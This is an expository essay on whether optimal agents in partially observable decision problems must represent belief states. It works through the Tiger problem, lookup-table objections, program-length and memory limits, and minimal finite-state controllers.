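# Do limits on memory and computation force an optimal agent to represent beliefs?

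## Belief states and what their sufficiency means

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts in a world it cannot fully see. At each step the agent chooses an action, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward and an observation, which gives some information about the state but may not reveal it fully. The model's central result, from the 1960s, is that the agent can act optimally while remembering only the probability of each hidden state given everything it has done and observed so far. This set of probabilities is called the posterior, or belief state.

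The sufficiency of belief states does not show that an agent must have beliefs inside it to act optimally under uncertainty. An agent with a table listing the right action for every possible sequence of observations would act just as well without computing any probabilities. But such a table is enormous, and real agents have limited memory, short programs and little time. Whether an optimal agent with those limits can do without the posterior depends on the limit and on what it means for an agent to "represent" a posterior.

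### The model and the Bayes update

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) sets out the model in the form now common in artificial intelligence. It has finite sets of states s, actions a and observations o, and three functions. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a takes the world from s to s′. The reward function R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for taking a in s. The observation function O(o | s′, a) is the probability of observing o after action a leads to s′. The agent tries to maximise its expected total reward, either over a fixed number of steps or over infinitely many steps, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

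The next state depends only on the current state and the action, which is what "Markov" refers to. The current observation and action may not be enough to predict the next observation. For example, two corridors may look identical but lead to different places. An agent that reacts only to what it sees now will therefore often do badly, so it needs some memory. Its history is everything it has observed and done so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for every history. If the agent sees its rewards, they belong in the history too, because they can carry information about the hidden state, as *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) points out.

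Write b(s) for the posterior probability of state s given the history. When the agent takes action a and then observes o, Bayes' rule turns b into a new posterior b′:

b′(s′) = [ O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ] / Pr(o | a, b)

Each term in the sum is the old probability of a state s times the chance that a leads from s to s′. The sum is therefore the probability of s′ after the action but before the observation. The factor O(o | s′, a) then weights that probability by how likely o would be if s′ were the true state. The denominator is the overall probability of observing o. It equals the numerator summed over all s′, so dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

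Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a corridor of four cells. The agent recognises the third cell, the goal, on arrival, but the other three look alike. It starts with probability 1/3 on each of cells 1, 2 and 4 and tries to step east. It moves east with probability 0.9 and west with probability 0.1, staying put if the wall at either end blocks it. Before observing its new cell, the agent assigns probability 0.067 to cell 1, 0.3 to cell 2, 1/3 to the goal and 0.3 to cell 4. It then does not see the goal, so the goal's probability drops to zero. Dividing the other probabilities by their total of 0.667 gives 0.1 for cell 1 and 0.45 each for cells 2 and 4.

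The belief update does not include the agent's policy. Mahajan proves this more generally in the *Introduction* to a set of lecture notes on POMDPs. In the formula for the posterior given a whole history, the terms that describe how the agent chose its actions appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel. Two agents with different policies therefore have the same posterior if they go through the same history. The posterior does depend on the model, that is, T, O and the starting probabilities.

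### The Tiger problem

A standard small example, also from Kaelbling and colleagues, puts an agent in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. The agent can open the left door, open the right door, or listen. Listening gives a reward of −1 and produces a growl from the left or the right, which matches the tiger's true side with probability 0.85. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. Opening either door also resets the game and puts the tiger behind either door with equal probability. The agent hears a sound at that moment too, but it is equally likely to come from the left or the right and carries no information. The reward reveals where the tiger was before the reset, which doesn't help the agent find it afterward.

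Let p be the posterior probability that the tiger is on the left. Listening does not move the tiger, so the transition term drops out of the update, and a left growl turns p into 0.85p / (0.85p + 0.15(1 − p)). The arithmetic is simpler in odds. A left growl multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by 0.85/0.15, about 5.67, and a right growl divides them by the same amount. The order of the growls makes no difference, and one left growl cancels one right growl. Since every game starts at even odds, the posterior depends only on d, the number of left growls minus the number of right growls since the last reset:

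p = 1 / (1 + (0.15/0.85)^d)

| d | Posterior that the tiger is on the left | Expected reward for opening the right door now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | about 0.970 | about +6.7 |

Negative values of d give the mirror image. Kaelbling and colleagues computed the optimal policy for the endless game with discounted rewards. The agent listens until one side leads by two growls, then opens the other door. An agent that remembered only which side was more likely could not follow this policy, because the tiger is probably on the left at both d = 1 and d = 2, but the agent should listen again at d = 1 and open the right door at d = 2.

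### The sufficiency theorem

In a POMDP with a known model and finitely many states, actions and observations, some policy that depends on the history only through the posterior is optimal among all policies that may use the entire history. If the number of steps is fixed in advance, the policy may also depend on how many are left. For example, in the Tiger problem at d = 2, the agent should open a door if it has one step left but listen again if it has two, because opening with two left would reset the game and leave the agent with nothing useful to do on the last step.

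The proof rests on two facts. The expected reward for action a is Σₛ b(s) R(s, a), which involves the history only through b. And the next posterior depends only on b, on a and on the next observation, whose probability also depends only on b and a. Now work backwards from the end. With one step left, the best action is whichever maximises Σₛ b(s) R(s, a), so the posterior is enough to find it. Suppose that with k − 1 steps left the best achievable total is some function V of the posterior. With k steps left, action a is then worth

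Q(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) V(b′)

where b′ is the posterior that follows observation o. Everything on the right depends on b and a alone. An agent that knows b can therefore find a best action, and the value of that action is again a function of b, so the argument repeats for k + 1 steps. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, state the corresponding theorem for endless discounted problems, where one fixed function from posteriors to actions is optimal at every step. They also note that an agent with access to its full history gains nothing from randomising.

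Several people share credit for the result. Simão, Suilen and Jansen (2023), in *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers*, follow common practice in citing both Åström (1965), *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, and Smallwood and Sondik (1973). Monahan (1982), in *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, gives a longer history, in which Shiryaev and Dynkin studied the problem first, Drake built the first explicit POMDP, and Striebel proved sufficiency for a wide class of control problems at about the same time as Åström's paper.

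The theorem replaces an ever-growing history with a point in a continuous space, which is not obviously easier to plan over. Smallwood and Sondik (1973), in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, made it usable by showing that with finitely many steps left the optimal payoff is a piecewise-linear, convex function of the state probabilities, and by giving an algorithm that exploits this. In the Tiger problem with one step left, listening is worth −1, opening the right door is worth 110p − 100, and opening the left door is worth 10 − 110p. Each payoff is a straight line in p, and the best payoff at each p is the highest line. The listening line is highest between p = 0.1 and p = 0.9, so the agent should listen in that range and open a door outside it. With more steps left, each line belongs to a whole plan that branches on future observations,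 but the number of plans is still finite. Kaelbling and colleagues later brought this work from operations research into artificial intelligence.

### Sufficient, and minimal sufficient

A sufficient statistic is a summary of the data that keeps everything relevant to a stated purpose. The posterior is sufficient for choosing actions, but so is the full history, so sufficiency alone gives no reason to prefer the posterior. Mahajan's notes identify the two properties that the backward argument needs. Given the action, the summary must determine the expected reward and the probabilities of its own next value. Any summary with both properties supports an optimal policy. For a machine that deteriorates unseen between inspections, the condition found at the last inspection (after any repair) and the time since then are enough. For an agent that sees the state several steps late, the latest state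 seen and the actions taken from that state onward are enough. Neither summary is a set of probabilities, although anyone who has the model can compute the posterior from it.

A sufficient statistic is minimal if it can be computed from every other sufficient statistic, so it draws no needless distinctions between histories. Any summary partitions histories by grouping those to which it assigns the same value. *Prediction Processes* (Shalizi, 2016) shows that, for predicting future observations, any two minimal sufficient statistics induce the same partition, leaving aside histories of probability zero. The minimal summary is therefore unique up to a one-to-one relabeling of its values.

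The posterior is a minimal summary of the history for estimating the current hidden state, because a summary that merged two histories with different posteriors would lose information about the state. It may not be minimal for earning reward. Suppose the hidden state of the Tiger problem also includes a lamp in the next room, which the agent sometimes hears clicking and which affects neither the tiger nor the payoffs. Each click changes the probability that the lamp is on, and therefore the posterior, but an agent can ignore the clicks without losing any reward.

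### Three claims about representing the posterior

"The agent represents the posterior" can mean any of the following:

1. Its behaviour depends on the history only through the posterior. After two histories with the same posterior it takes the same action, or the same actions with the same probabilities.
2. Its memory groups histories exactly as the posterior does. It ends up in the same memory state after two histories if, and only if, the two posteriors are equal.
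3. It holds the posterior's numbers inside it and updates them by Bayes' rule.

The sufficiency theorem is about behaviour, and it shows that some optimal policy fits claim 1. Nayebi (2026) points out in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that the classical results are constructive. They show how to express optimal behaviour in terms of belief, but not that an agent must have beliefs.

They do not even show that every optimal policy fits claim 1. According to Mahajan's notes, a policy is optimal exactly when it picks a best action after each history, and it may choose between tied actions on any grounds. Suppose the agent in the Tiger problem can listen with its left ear or its right ear, at the same cost and with the same accuracy. One policy listens first with the left ear and after that always uses the ear on the side of the first growl. The posterior is 0.5 whether the agent hears growls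 on the left then the right, or on the right then the left, but it listens next with a different ear in each case. The policy is still optimal. Symmetries in a problem and actions that make no difference easily produce such ties.

Claim 2 concerns the mechanism that produces the policy, and different mechanisms can produce the same policy. An agent that plays the Tiger problem perfectly might store the full list of growls and recount them at each step. Its behaviour fits claim 1, but its memory distinguishes "left, right" from "right, left", even though both give the same posterior. The agent that ignores the lamp also plays optimally, but its memory merges histories that give different posteriors over the full state.

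The gap between claims 2 and 3 is narrower and easier to dispute. Suppose an agent keeps d in a counter. It adds 1 for a left growl, subtracts 1 for a right growl, and resets to 0 when it opens a door. Each value of d corresponds to exactly one posterior, so the counter groups histories as claim 2 requires, yet the agent contains no probabilities. One could reply that d is the posterior in other units, because the log odds equal d times log(0.85/0.15), and adding 1 to the counter is then Bayes' rule on a logarithmic scale.

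That reply works for an observer who already knows that listening is right 85% of the time, but the counter does not contain that figure. If listening were right only 65% of the time, the counter would run the same way, but d = 2 would correspond to a posterior of about 0.775 instead of 0.970. Kaelbling and colleagues found that at that accuracy the agent should wait for a lead of five growls. The reliability of the growls affects the agent only through the lead at which it opens a door, which its designer can work out beforehand. So the counter fits claim 2 but, on a strict reading, not claim 3.

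An agent can also use the posterior once and then drop it. Kaelbling and colleagues observe that once an agent has found the best plan for its current posterior, it can follow the plan's branches from one observation to the next without updating the posterior. Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026) note in *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs* that an agent with finitely many memory states generally cannot maintain the posterior exactly in any case, because the posterior ranges over a continuum.

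## The lookup-table objection and limits on program length

The case against a necessary posterior needs only a very large table, and it rests on three premises.

A problem with a fixed number of steps and finitely many actions and observations has finitely many histories, so a table that lists an action for each history can represent any policy.

A lookup table that lists an optimal policy's action after every history is also optimal, because expected reward depends only on what an agent does after each history.

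An agent that uses a lookup table finds the row that matches its history and takes the action written there. It doesn't compute a posterior, and neither the table nor the agent's memory contains any probabilities.

So some optimal agents do not store the posterior's numbers or update them by Bayes' rule. If the problem never ends, the table would need infinitely many rows, but with a discount factor γ < 1, a finite table can come as close to optimal as one likes. If the best and worst rewards differ by D, a table covering T steps loses at most γ^T × D/(1 − γ), whatever the agent does afterwards. In the Tiger problem D is 110, so with γ = 0.95 a table covering 240 steps loses less than 0.01.

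### Block's conversation machine

An earlier version of the argument comes from the philosophy of mind. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) imagined a machine built to pass an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. People can type only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour, so a large team could in principle list every string in which one party's replies make sense. To keep the replies consistent, the team might answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types that string's second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine searches the strings that begin with A, B, C, and so on. In a simpler version, the team stores a tree with one reply on each branch, and the machine walks down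 it. Each point in that tree is a history and the reply stored there is an action, so the machine follows a lookup-table policy.

Block argued against the view that a capacity for sensible conversation is enough for intelligence. The machine has this capacity, but Block judged it to have "the intelligence of a toaster", so whether behaviour is intelligent must depend partly on the internal process that produces it. The same argument about posteriors is stronger because it does not rely on intuitions about intelligence, and whether a procedure applies Bayes' rule is a clearer question than whether it is intelligent.

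Block also considered the objection that the machine would be too large to build. If there are 10^15 meaningful sentences and an hour of conversation contains 100 sentences, the machine would need roughly 10^1500 strings, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block replied that any logically possible counterexample refutes a claim about what intelligence is, whether or not it is feasible. Likewise, "every optimal agent has a posterior" is a mathematical claim, so a table too big to build still refutes it.

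One can amend the claim to exclude such tables. Block discussed an amendment that requires an intelligent agent to produce sensible replies without an exponential explosion of search, and he raised two objections. First, the amendment places a condition on the agent's inner workings, which concedes that behaviour alone does not show whether an agent is intelligent. Second, it invites new counterexamples, such as a computer that reproduces a person's replies by calculating the path of every particle in the person's body. Both objections apply to a limit on program length, since it is also a condition on the agent's inner workings, and excluding tables does not determine which other programs qualify.

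### What the table keeps

The table-driven agent remembers far more than an agent with beliefs. Suppose the agent in the Tiger problem must listen 100 times before doing anything else. There are 2^100, or about 1.27 × 10^30, possible sequences of growls, and the table has a row for each, so finding the right row takes 100 bits of memory. The posterior depends only on d, the number of left growls minus the number of right growls. After 100 growls, d is an even number from −100 to 100, which makes 101 possible values, or about 6.7 bits. The value d = 0 alone covers about 10^29 sequences, and the table has a separate row for each of them, all with the same action.

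Anyone who has the model can compute the posterior from the agent's row in the table. Histories with different posteriors always have different rows, so half of claim 2 holds, but the other half fails because histories with equal posteriors also have different rows. The objection therefore shows that optimality alone does not make an agent merge histories, but not that an optimal agent can lack the information needed to compute the posterior. To make an agent merge histories with equal posteriors, a limit has to penalize keeping them separate.

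### Where the table came from

Whatever filled in the table's rows may have used a posterior to do so. Block makes a similar point about his conversation machine: "All the intelligence it exhibits is that of its programmers." If the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block took this as a reason to deny that the machine is intelligent. A defender of necessary representation can use the same observation to argue that beliefs were still needed, but earlier, in whatever filled in the table.

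John Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) asks whether a system that reliably steers distant parts of the world must contain a world model and a search process, and its comments include a similar exchange. Alex Flint gave the example of a computer that waits 24 hours and then takes over other machines with a stored exploit. It has no world model and does no planning. Eigil Rischel answered that such a computer is unlikely to exist without a programmer, who does have a world model. Flint replied that the exploit is much simpler than a human being, so the programmer is less likely than the exploit to arise from nothing.

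The process that fills the table need not compute a posterior. Take a version of the Tiger problem that lasts at most three moves and ends when the agent opens a door. Seven histories matter: no growls yet, one growl (left or right), and two growls (four possible sequences). With three actions to choose from after each history, there are 3^7 = 2,187 possible tables. A blind procedure could play every table many thousands of times and keep the one with the highest average reward. Under the one best table, the agent listens twice, opens the door away from the growls if they agree, and listens again if they don't, which earns about 2.7 a game. The procedure finds this table by comparing average rewards, without estimating where the tiger is.

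One could call the whole search a kind of representation. In the same comments, Adam Jermyn allowed that natural selection "kind of" has a world model, but thought the description needed caveats. Using the word this broadly makes the necessity claim safer but much less informative. The reply also concerns how the table was made, while the three claims about representing the posterior concern the agent that is acting. If a Bayesian filled in one table and blind search filled in an identical one, both would give the same policy and use the same memory, so each claim would hold for both tables or for neither.

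### Bounding the length of the program

A more direct response is to rule out lookup tables by limiting program length. Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, proposed this as part of an attempt to say when agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure. Altair takes this structure to consist of a world model, a planner and a representation of the agent's values. The world model starts out uninformed and updates on observations, roughly as in Bayesian inference, so it is close to a posterior.

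The proposal filters a class of policies, each with a description length. The first step is to run every policy in every environment of some varied class and discard the policies that perform poorly. Tables survive this step, since any good policy has a table version. The second step is to discard every policy whose description exceeds a set length. A table needs a row for every observation sequence, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with time, so tables exceed the limit when runs are long. Altair hopes the remaining policies will have more and more agent structure as the runs get longer, the required performance rises and the length limit falls. Because very short programs have limited abilities, Altair keeps the limit above the length of a policy that does have the structure.

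Altair does not offer this as a theorem or even a conjecture, because "degree of agent structure" has no definition yet. The proposal allows for the opposite result, in which some policies perform perfectly with no agent structure.

The claim about size is much easier to defend. Ginsberg had made it earlier in *Universal Planning*, against planners who wanted to analyse every situation beforehand and store what to do in each. Ginsberg argued that the table must in general grow exponentially with the complexity of the domain, even if the analysis requires no computation.

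Alfred Harwood's *ruling out lookup tables* (2025) turns this into a formula, and allows the table to use the best possible compression. Harwood counts a program as a lookup table if it stores some representation of each input and its output, and searches through them for the answer. Let the table have m cells in all, half for inputs and half for outputs, and let the i-th distinct string appear in nᵢ of them. The program may replace that string with a codeword of lᵢ bits, so the cells take up Σ nᵢlᵢ bits in total. The codewords cannot all be short. For a reader to tell where one ends and the next begins, their lengths must satisfy Σ 2^(−lᵢ) ≤ 1, a condition known as the Kraft–McMillan inequality. Minimising the total under this condition gives lᵢ = log₂(m/nᵢ), so frequent strings get the short codewords, and the smallest table has length

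L = Σ nᵢ log₂(m/nᵢ)

The search routine and the decoder come on top of that.

Harwood's example is a black box that appends a thousand zeros to whatever string it receives. Suppose the program inside is a million bits long and all the test inputs and outputs differ from one another, so each string appears once and L = m log₂ m. L reaches a million at about 63,000 cells, or 31,500 inputs. If the box answers more inputs than that correctly, it does not contain a lookup table. Harwood adds that it may still not contain the intended function, because a different function could give the same outputs on every input tested.

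The formula gives about 1.3 × 10^32 bits for the agent that listens 100 times. But if the rows stand in a fixed order, a row's position identifies its history, so the table need not store the histories. Two bits per row are enough to name one of three actions, which reduces the total to about 2.5 × 10^30 bits. Harwood's formula is therefore not a lower bound for everything that could reasonably be called a lookup table. The difference hardly matters for policies over long histories, because both figures are far too large to be practical, while a program that counts growls takes a few lines.

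### Tables and computation mixed together

Several commenters on Harwood's post objected that tables and computation lie on a spectrum. One asked about a program that can check an answer but can find the right one only by trying every possibility. Another example was a program that reduces its input to a remainder, x mod N, and looks up the result in a table. Another commenter noted that a program could hash its input before consulting the table.

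Harwood accepted that some programs combine tables with computation but still distinguished the two. A pure table has an identifiable row for each input, unlike a program that computes the function. A program that computes x mod 10 and then looks up the square of the result captures something real about the function it imitates, even though it contains a table of ten squares. Harwood also conceded that only the number of distinct outputs can be used to rule out a table anywhere in the program.

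For policies, this concession is nearly total. The agent in the Tiger problem has three actions, so its outputs could come from a table with three rows. A program might well keep a running count of growls and look up the action in a small table indexed by the count. Harwood's bound rules out a table indexed by whole histories but allows this smaller one.

Another commenter thought that the choice between a table and an algorithm almost never matters as much as the choice of algorithm. This seems right for the question of whether a program represents the posterior, because if we learn that a program is not a table, we learn only that it exploits some regularity in the map from histories to actions. That regularity might be that many histories share a posterior, but it might be something else.

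### Robustness in place of length

Altair also suggested another way to filter out lookup tables, which is to widen the range of environments. A finite table has rows only for the situations someone put into it, so it should fail as the range grows, while a policy with the right structure may keep working. Harwood similarly defended the distinction by arguing that two AI systems with identical behaviour in training, one using a table and one computing, could behave differently on new inputs.

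A small theorem applies to environments that grow without end, adding new starting situations and goals at each stage. A policy's score is the sum of its chances of success over all these situations and goals. A finite lookup table covers only finitely many of them, and its agent takes a default action on all the others. Its score can therefore exceed the score of always taking the default action by at most a fixed amount, however large the environment becomes. So a policy whose lead over every constant policy grows without limit cannot be a finite table with a default.

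Such a policy must use at least two actions on infinitely many inputs each, since otherwise it would be a default with finitely many exceptions. Suppose a machine with finitely many states carries out the policy, reading its input one symbol at a time. On any input longer than the number of states, the machine must return to a state it has already visited. It must therefore contain a loop on the way to each of the two actions. These loops are often separate, but the two actions can share one. For example, a machine that alternates between two states, one for each action, takes one action on inputs of even length and the other on inputs of odd length.

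This is an inference from behaviour to structure, but it establishes little structure. The ring of two states responds only to the length of its input, not to its contents. A loop makes the machine treat infinitely many inputs alike, but doesn't determine which ones. The theorem doesn't connect this grouping to hidden states or their probabilities.

### Information shared with the world

Other results use measures of information to prove that a successful policy must carry information about its environment, which sounds closer to a belief.

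In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider a world with n states and m actions in which the agent always sees the current state. An observer starts with a uniform distribution over all possible transition probabilities, then learns which deterministic policy is optimal for some reward that varies between states. This gives the observer exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the world. Swapping the effects of actions turns a world where one policy is best into a world where another is, and ties have probability zero, so each of the m^n deterministic policies is equally likely to be optimal. Learning which one is optimal therefore provides log₂(m^n) = n log₂ m bits.

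With three states and two actions, that comes to 3 bits about a world that has 12 free parameters. But writing the policy as a table, with one of m actions for each of n states, also takes exactly n log₂ m bits. We therefore cannot tell from this shared information whether the agent has a table or a model. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about how an agent stores the information. And since the agent sees the state, it has no uncertainty about it for a posterior to describe.

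Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, works with the lengths of programs. The paper revisits an old thesis from cybernetics that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A world W and a regulator R are deterministic programs that exchange signals for a fixed number of steps and produce a readout x, such as the record of a room's temperature errors under a thermostat. The complexity K of any object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The shared information is

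M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W, R)

which is the number of bits one saves by describing the world and the regulator together. Ruffini counts R as containing a model of W when M is positive, or equivalently when knowing R shortens the description of W.

Good regulation, in this setting, makes the readout simpler. Let Δ be the complexity of the readout with the regulator switched off minus its complexity with the regulator on. An observer who sees x, and who gives a program of length ℓ a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), assigns the pair a probability of at most

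Pr(W, R | x) ≤ C × 2^M(W:R) × 2^(−Δ)

where C is a constant. The reasoning is short. Observing x leaves each pair that could have produced it with a probability of about 2^(K(x) − K(W, R)), so long explanations count for little. The world on its own produces the unregulated readout, so K(W) is at least about as large as that readout's complexity. Substituting this, and rewriting K(W, R) in terms of M, gives the bound. If regulation saves 50 bits, a pair that shares nothing has a probability of at most C × 2^(−50).

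The comparison with the unregulated case is essential because, as Ruffini points out, a simple world and a simple regulator could produce a simple readout without sharing any information. The bound applies to each pair of world and regulator separately. Ruffini also states that the total probability of all pairs whose shared information falls k bits short of Δ shrinks like 2^(−k). That does not follow from the bound on single pairs alone, since many improbable pairs can have a large total probability.

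Even if we accept the result in full, it does not show that the agent has a posterior over hidden states. The probabilities in the theorem are those of an outside observer guessing which programs are running, not the regulator's. M measures how much the text of the regulator's program reveals about the kind of world it was made for, whereas a posterior concerns the current state of that world and changes with every observation. For example, the Tiger counter's rule of opening a door at a lead of two reveals something about the accuracy of listening, since at 65% accuracy the agent should wait for a larger lead. That information is in the program from the start and does not change when the agent hears a growl.

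A lookup table also passes Ruffini's test. A table of the best responses to a world can contain a lot of information about that world, and so shorten the world's description. On goals and planning, Ruffini claims only that the regulator behaves as if it minimised the complexity of the readout. The regulator need not contain a planner or compute any complexity.

### Short programs without a posterior

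Levesque (2009), in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, argues that without a lookup table, the only way to get sums right is to actually add. In his thought experiment, someone who cannot add sits in a room and receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers to sum. Book A lists the sum of every possible list, so the person only has to look up the answer. It would need 10^200 entries, and Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10^100. Leaving most of the entries out doesn't help, because a book with 10^20 of them would almost never contain the list the person received. Book B is a pamphlet with a table for adding single digits and four short procedures for handling columns and carrying. Levesque holds that a person who memorises it has learned to add. Any workable method must take the numbers apart, operate on the pieces and put the results together, and Levesque would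 call any such method addition, however odd.

The argument is persuasive for sums, but it does not apply to posteriors. The person in the room has to produce the sum itself, and any general method of doing so counts as "addition". If an agent had to print its posterior at every step, one could argue in the same way that any short program that succeeds must be computing posteriors. But an agent in a POMDP only has to produce an action. Many posteriors call for the same action, and a short program can compute that action without using probabilities.

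Wall-following is such a route. As Altair notes, an agent that keeps to the left-hand wall always reaches the end of a maze without loops. If success only means getting there eventually, this policy is optimal in every such maze. The program is very short, and the agent doesn't need to remember where it has been. Two agents deep in different mazes may sense the same wall on their left and make the same move, though the posteriors over the layout and their own position would be completely different. Nobody could recover those posteriors from what the agents retain. A limit on program length doesn't rule out this policy, and if anything favours it. But the example depends on a lenient measure of success, because an agent rewarded for speed would do better with a map.

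The counter in the Tiger problem, which fits claim 2, is also short enough to meet the limit, but its memory is very different. A limit on program length therefore permits both a memory that groups histories as the posterior does and one that discards nearly everything the posterior contains.

Some short programs contain a full model of the world but never form a posterior. One such program stores the transition, observation and reward functions and chooses its actions by brute force. For each plan, it goes through every possible path of the hidden state, past and future. It multiplies the joint probability of the path and the observations so far by the reward the plan would earn on that path, then adds up these products to get the plan's score. It follows the plan with the highest score. This plan is optimal because each score equals the plan's expected reward under the posterior times the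 probability of the observations, which is the same for every plan.

After two left growls in the Tiger problem, for example, the score for opening the right door is

½ × 0.85² × 10 + ½ × 0.15² × (−100) ≈ 2.49

and the score for listening is about −0.37. Dividing both by 0.3725, the probability of hearing two left growls, gives the familiar 6.7 and −1, but the program has no need to divide. In so small a problem one could object that the weights ½ × 0.85² and ½ × 0.15² are the posterior in all but scale. The objection weakens when the hidden state moves. Many paths then end in the same state, and the program never adds up their weights to find how probable that state is.

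Flint described a similar program in the comments on Wentworth's post. It starts with a plan, samples several world models, scores each model by how well it fits the data, and adjusts the plan a little for each model in proportion to its score. It then repeats these steps. In the long run it should reach the same plan as an agent that first computes a probability distribution over models and then plans with it. But it never stores a distribution, or even a single best model, and someone with only the machine code might struggle to tell which part was modelling and which was planning. Flint expected this program to need more computation in general than one that models first and then plans, and thought it would be very interesting to show that the most efficient version must separate modelling from planning.

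A limit on a program's length does not limit how much computation it uses. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that even an environment with a short description can take extensive computation to predict. It also describes AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which averages over every computable environment, giving shorter programs more weight. The definition of AIXI's policy leaves out the computation the agent would need. Hutter has considered bounds on both time and length, and of the two, the time bound would count against the brute-force program.

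A limit on program length also doesn't limit how much the program remembers while it runs. The agent that stores every growl and recounts the list before each move has a program about as short as the counter's, and its length stays the same however long the game goes on. After 100 growls, this agent holds 100 bits and, like the lookup table, keeps every history separate, while the counter holds fewer than 7 bits. Almost any program that updates a posterior has a counterpart that stores the raw history and recomputes what it needs each time. The counterpart is perhaps a few lines longer, so a length limit with room for those lines allows both.

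## What a memory limit makes an optimal policy keep

Unlike a limit on program length, a limit on memory stops an agent from storing every growl it hears. An agent with 3 bits of memory, for example, has only eight memory states, so it must treat many different histories alike. It stays optimal only if it groups the right histories together.

In the plain Tiger problem, an agent with the least memory that allows optimal play must merge exactly the histories that share a posterior. In many problems, it can also merge histories with different posteriors and still play optimally. In others, the state of the smallest sufficient memory is not a function of the posterior.

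### Finite-state controllers

A finite-state controller is a policy with a fixed number of memory states. Each state has an action, and an update rule gives the next state from the current one and the latest observation. Running a controller takes almost no computation, because the agent only has to take the action for its current state and apply the update rule after each observation.

In *Solving POMDPs by Searching in Policy Space*, Hansen (2013) searched directly for good controllers. Most earlier algorithms computed the agent's expected reward from each posterior and left the policy implicit in those values, so an agent that used them had to keep its posterior up to date.

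Some papers, such as *My Brain is Full* (Lusena, Li and colleagues, 2013), let the action depend on the latest observation as well as on the memory state. The Tiger controller needs four states if the action can depend on the latest growl, and five if each state has one fixed action. The counts below are for controllers with one fixed action per state.

No fixed amount of memory is enough for every problem. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to bound the size of an optimal controller from the size of the problem. Toussaint, Charlin and Poupart (2012) write in *Hierarchical POMDP Controller Optimization by Likelihood Maximization* that the optimal controller for many problems grows doubly exponentially with the number of steps, and may be infinite if the problem never ends. When the optimal controller is infinite, an agent with finite memory gets less than the optimal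 reward.

Finite memory is always enough, though, when the goal is to avoid certain bad states forever with a probability above some threshold. Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) prove in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* that if any policy meets the threshold, some finite-state controller does too.

The proof builds the controller in two parts. Let W be the set of posteriors from which the agent can stay safe with certainty. A policy has no chance of staying safe forever unless it reaches W, so a policy that meets the threshold must reach W within some finite number of steps with probability still above the threshold. The controller copies this policy for that many steps, much as a lookup table would. Once it reaches W, it switches to a finite-memory policy that keeps it safe.

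For the second part, the agent only needs to know which hidden states are still possible, not how probable each one is, because staying safe with certainty means avoiding every risk, however small. The set of possible states is a coarser summary of the posterior. With n hidden states, there are at most 2^n − 1 such sets but infinitely many posteriors.

### When two histories can share a memory state

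In the 1950s, John Myhill and Anil Nerode worked out which inputs a machine that recognises a formal language can treat as the same without error. Their construction also applies to policies.

Take a policy π, and call two histories h and h′ equivalent if

π(hw) = π(h′w) for every finite sequence w of further observations, including the empty one.

In words, the policy takes the same action after both histories, and its later actions also match as long as the same observations follow both. The sequence w can omit the agent's actions because the policy determines them.

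The smallest controller for π has one memory state for each group of equivalent histories. Its action and update rule are well defined because π takes the same action after equivalent histories, and those histories remain equivalent after any further observation. No controller for π can have fewer states. If two histories lead to the same memory state, the controller must act the same way after both from then on, so the histories must be equivalent. Every controller for π therefore either uses these groups or splits some of them further, so the smallest controller is unique up to recoding.

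For the Tiger policy that opens a door when one side leads by two growls, a short table shows all the groups:

| Growls since the last reset | Action now | Next action after a left growl | Next action after a right growl |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Listen | Listen | Listen |
| Left | Listen | Open right door | Listen |
| Right | Listen | Listen | Open left door |
| Left, left | Open right door | Listen | Listen |
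| Right, right | Open left door | Listen | Listen |

No two rows are the same, so the controller needs at least five states. Five are also enough, one for each value of d from −2 to 2. Every other history belongs with one of these rows. For example, "left, right" belongs with "none", because both have d = 0.

Algorithms that compress policies use the same kind of table. *Learning Explainable and Better Performing Representations of POMDP Strategies* (Bork, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) adapts L*, Dana Angluin's algorithm for learning automata. The rows of the table are histories, the columns are possible continuations, and the entries are actions. The algorithm merges rows whose entries match into one memory state. If the resulting controller differs from the original policy on a sequence of observations, the algorithm adds that sequence and its prefixes as new columns and repeats the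 process.

Bork and colleagues applied this to policies that a program had computed by exploring posteriors. In one case, a policy covering 4,517 posteriors became a controller with 12 states. More than 80% of the controllers had fewer than ten states, and more than half had fewer than four. The original policies were only approximately optimal, because the program stopped exploring at some depth. The figures therefore show how much information a reasonably good policy can discard, and the amount may differ for an optimal policy.

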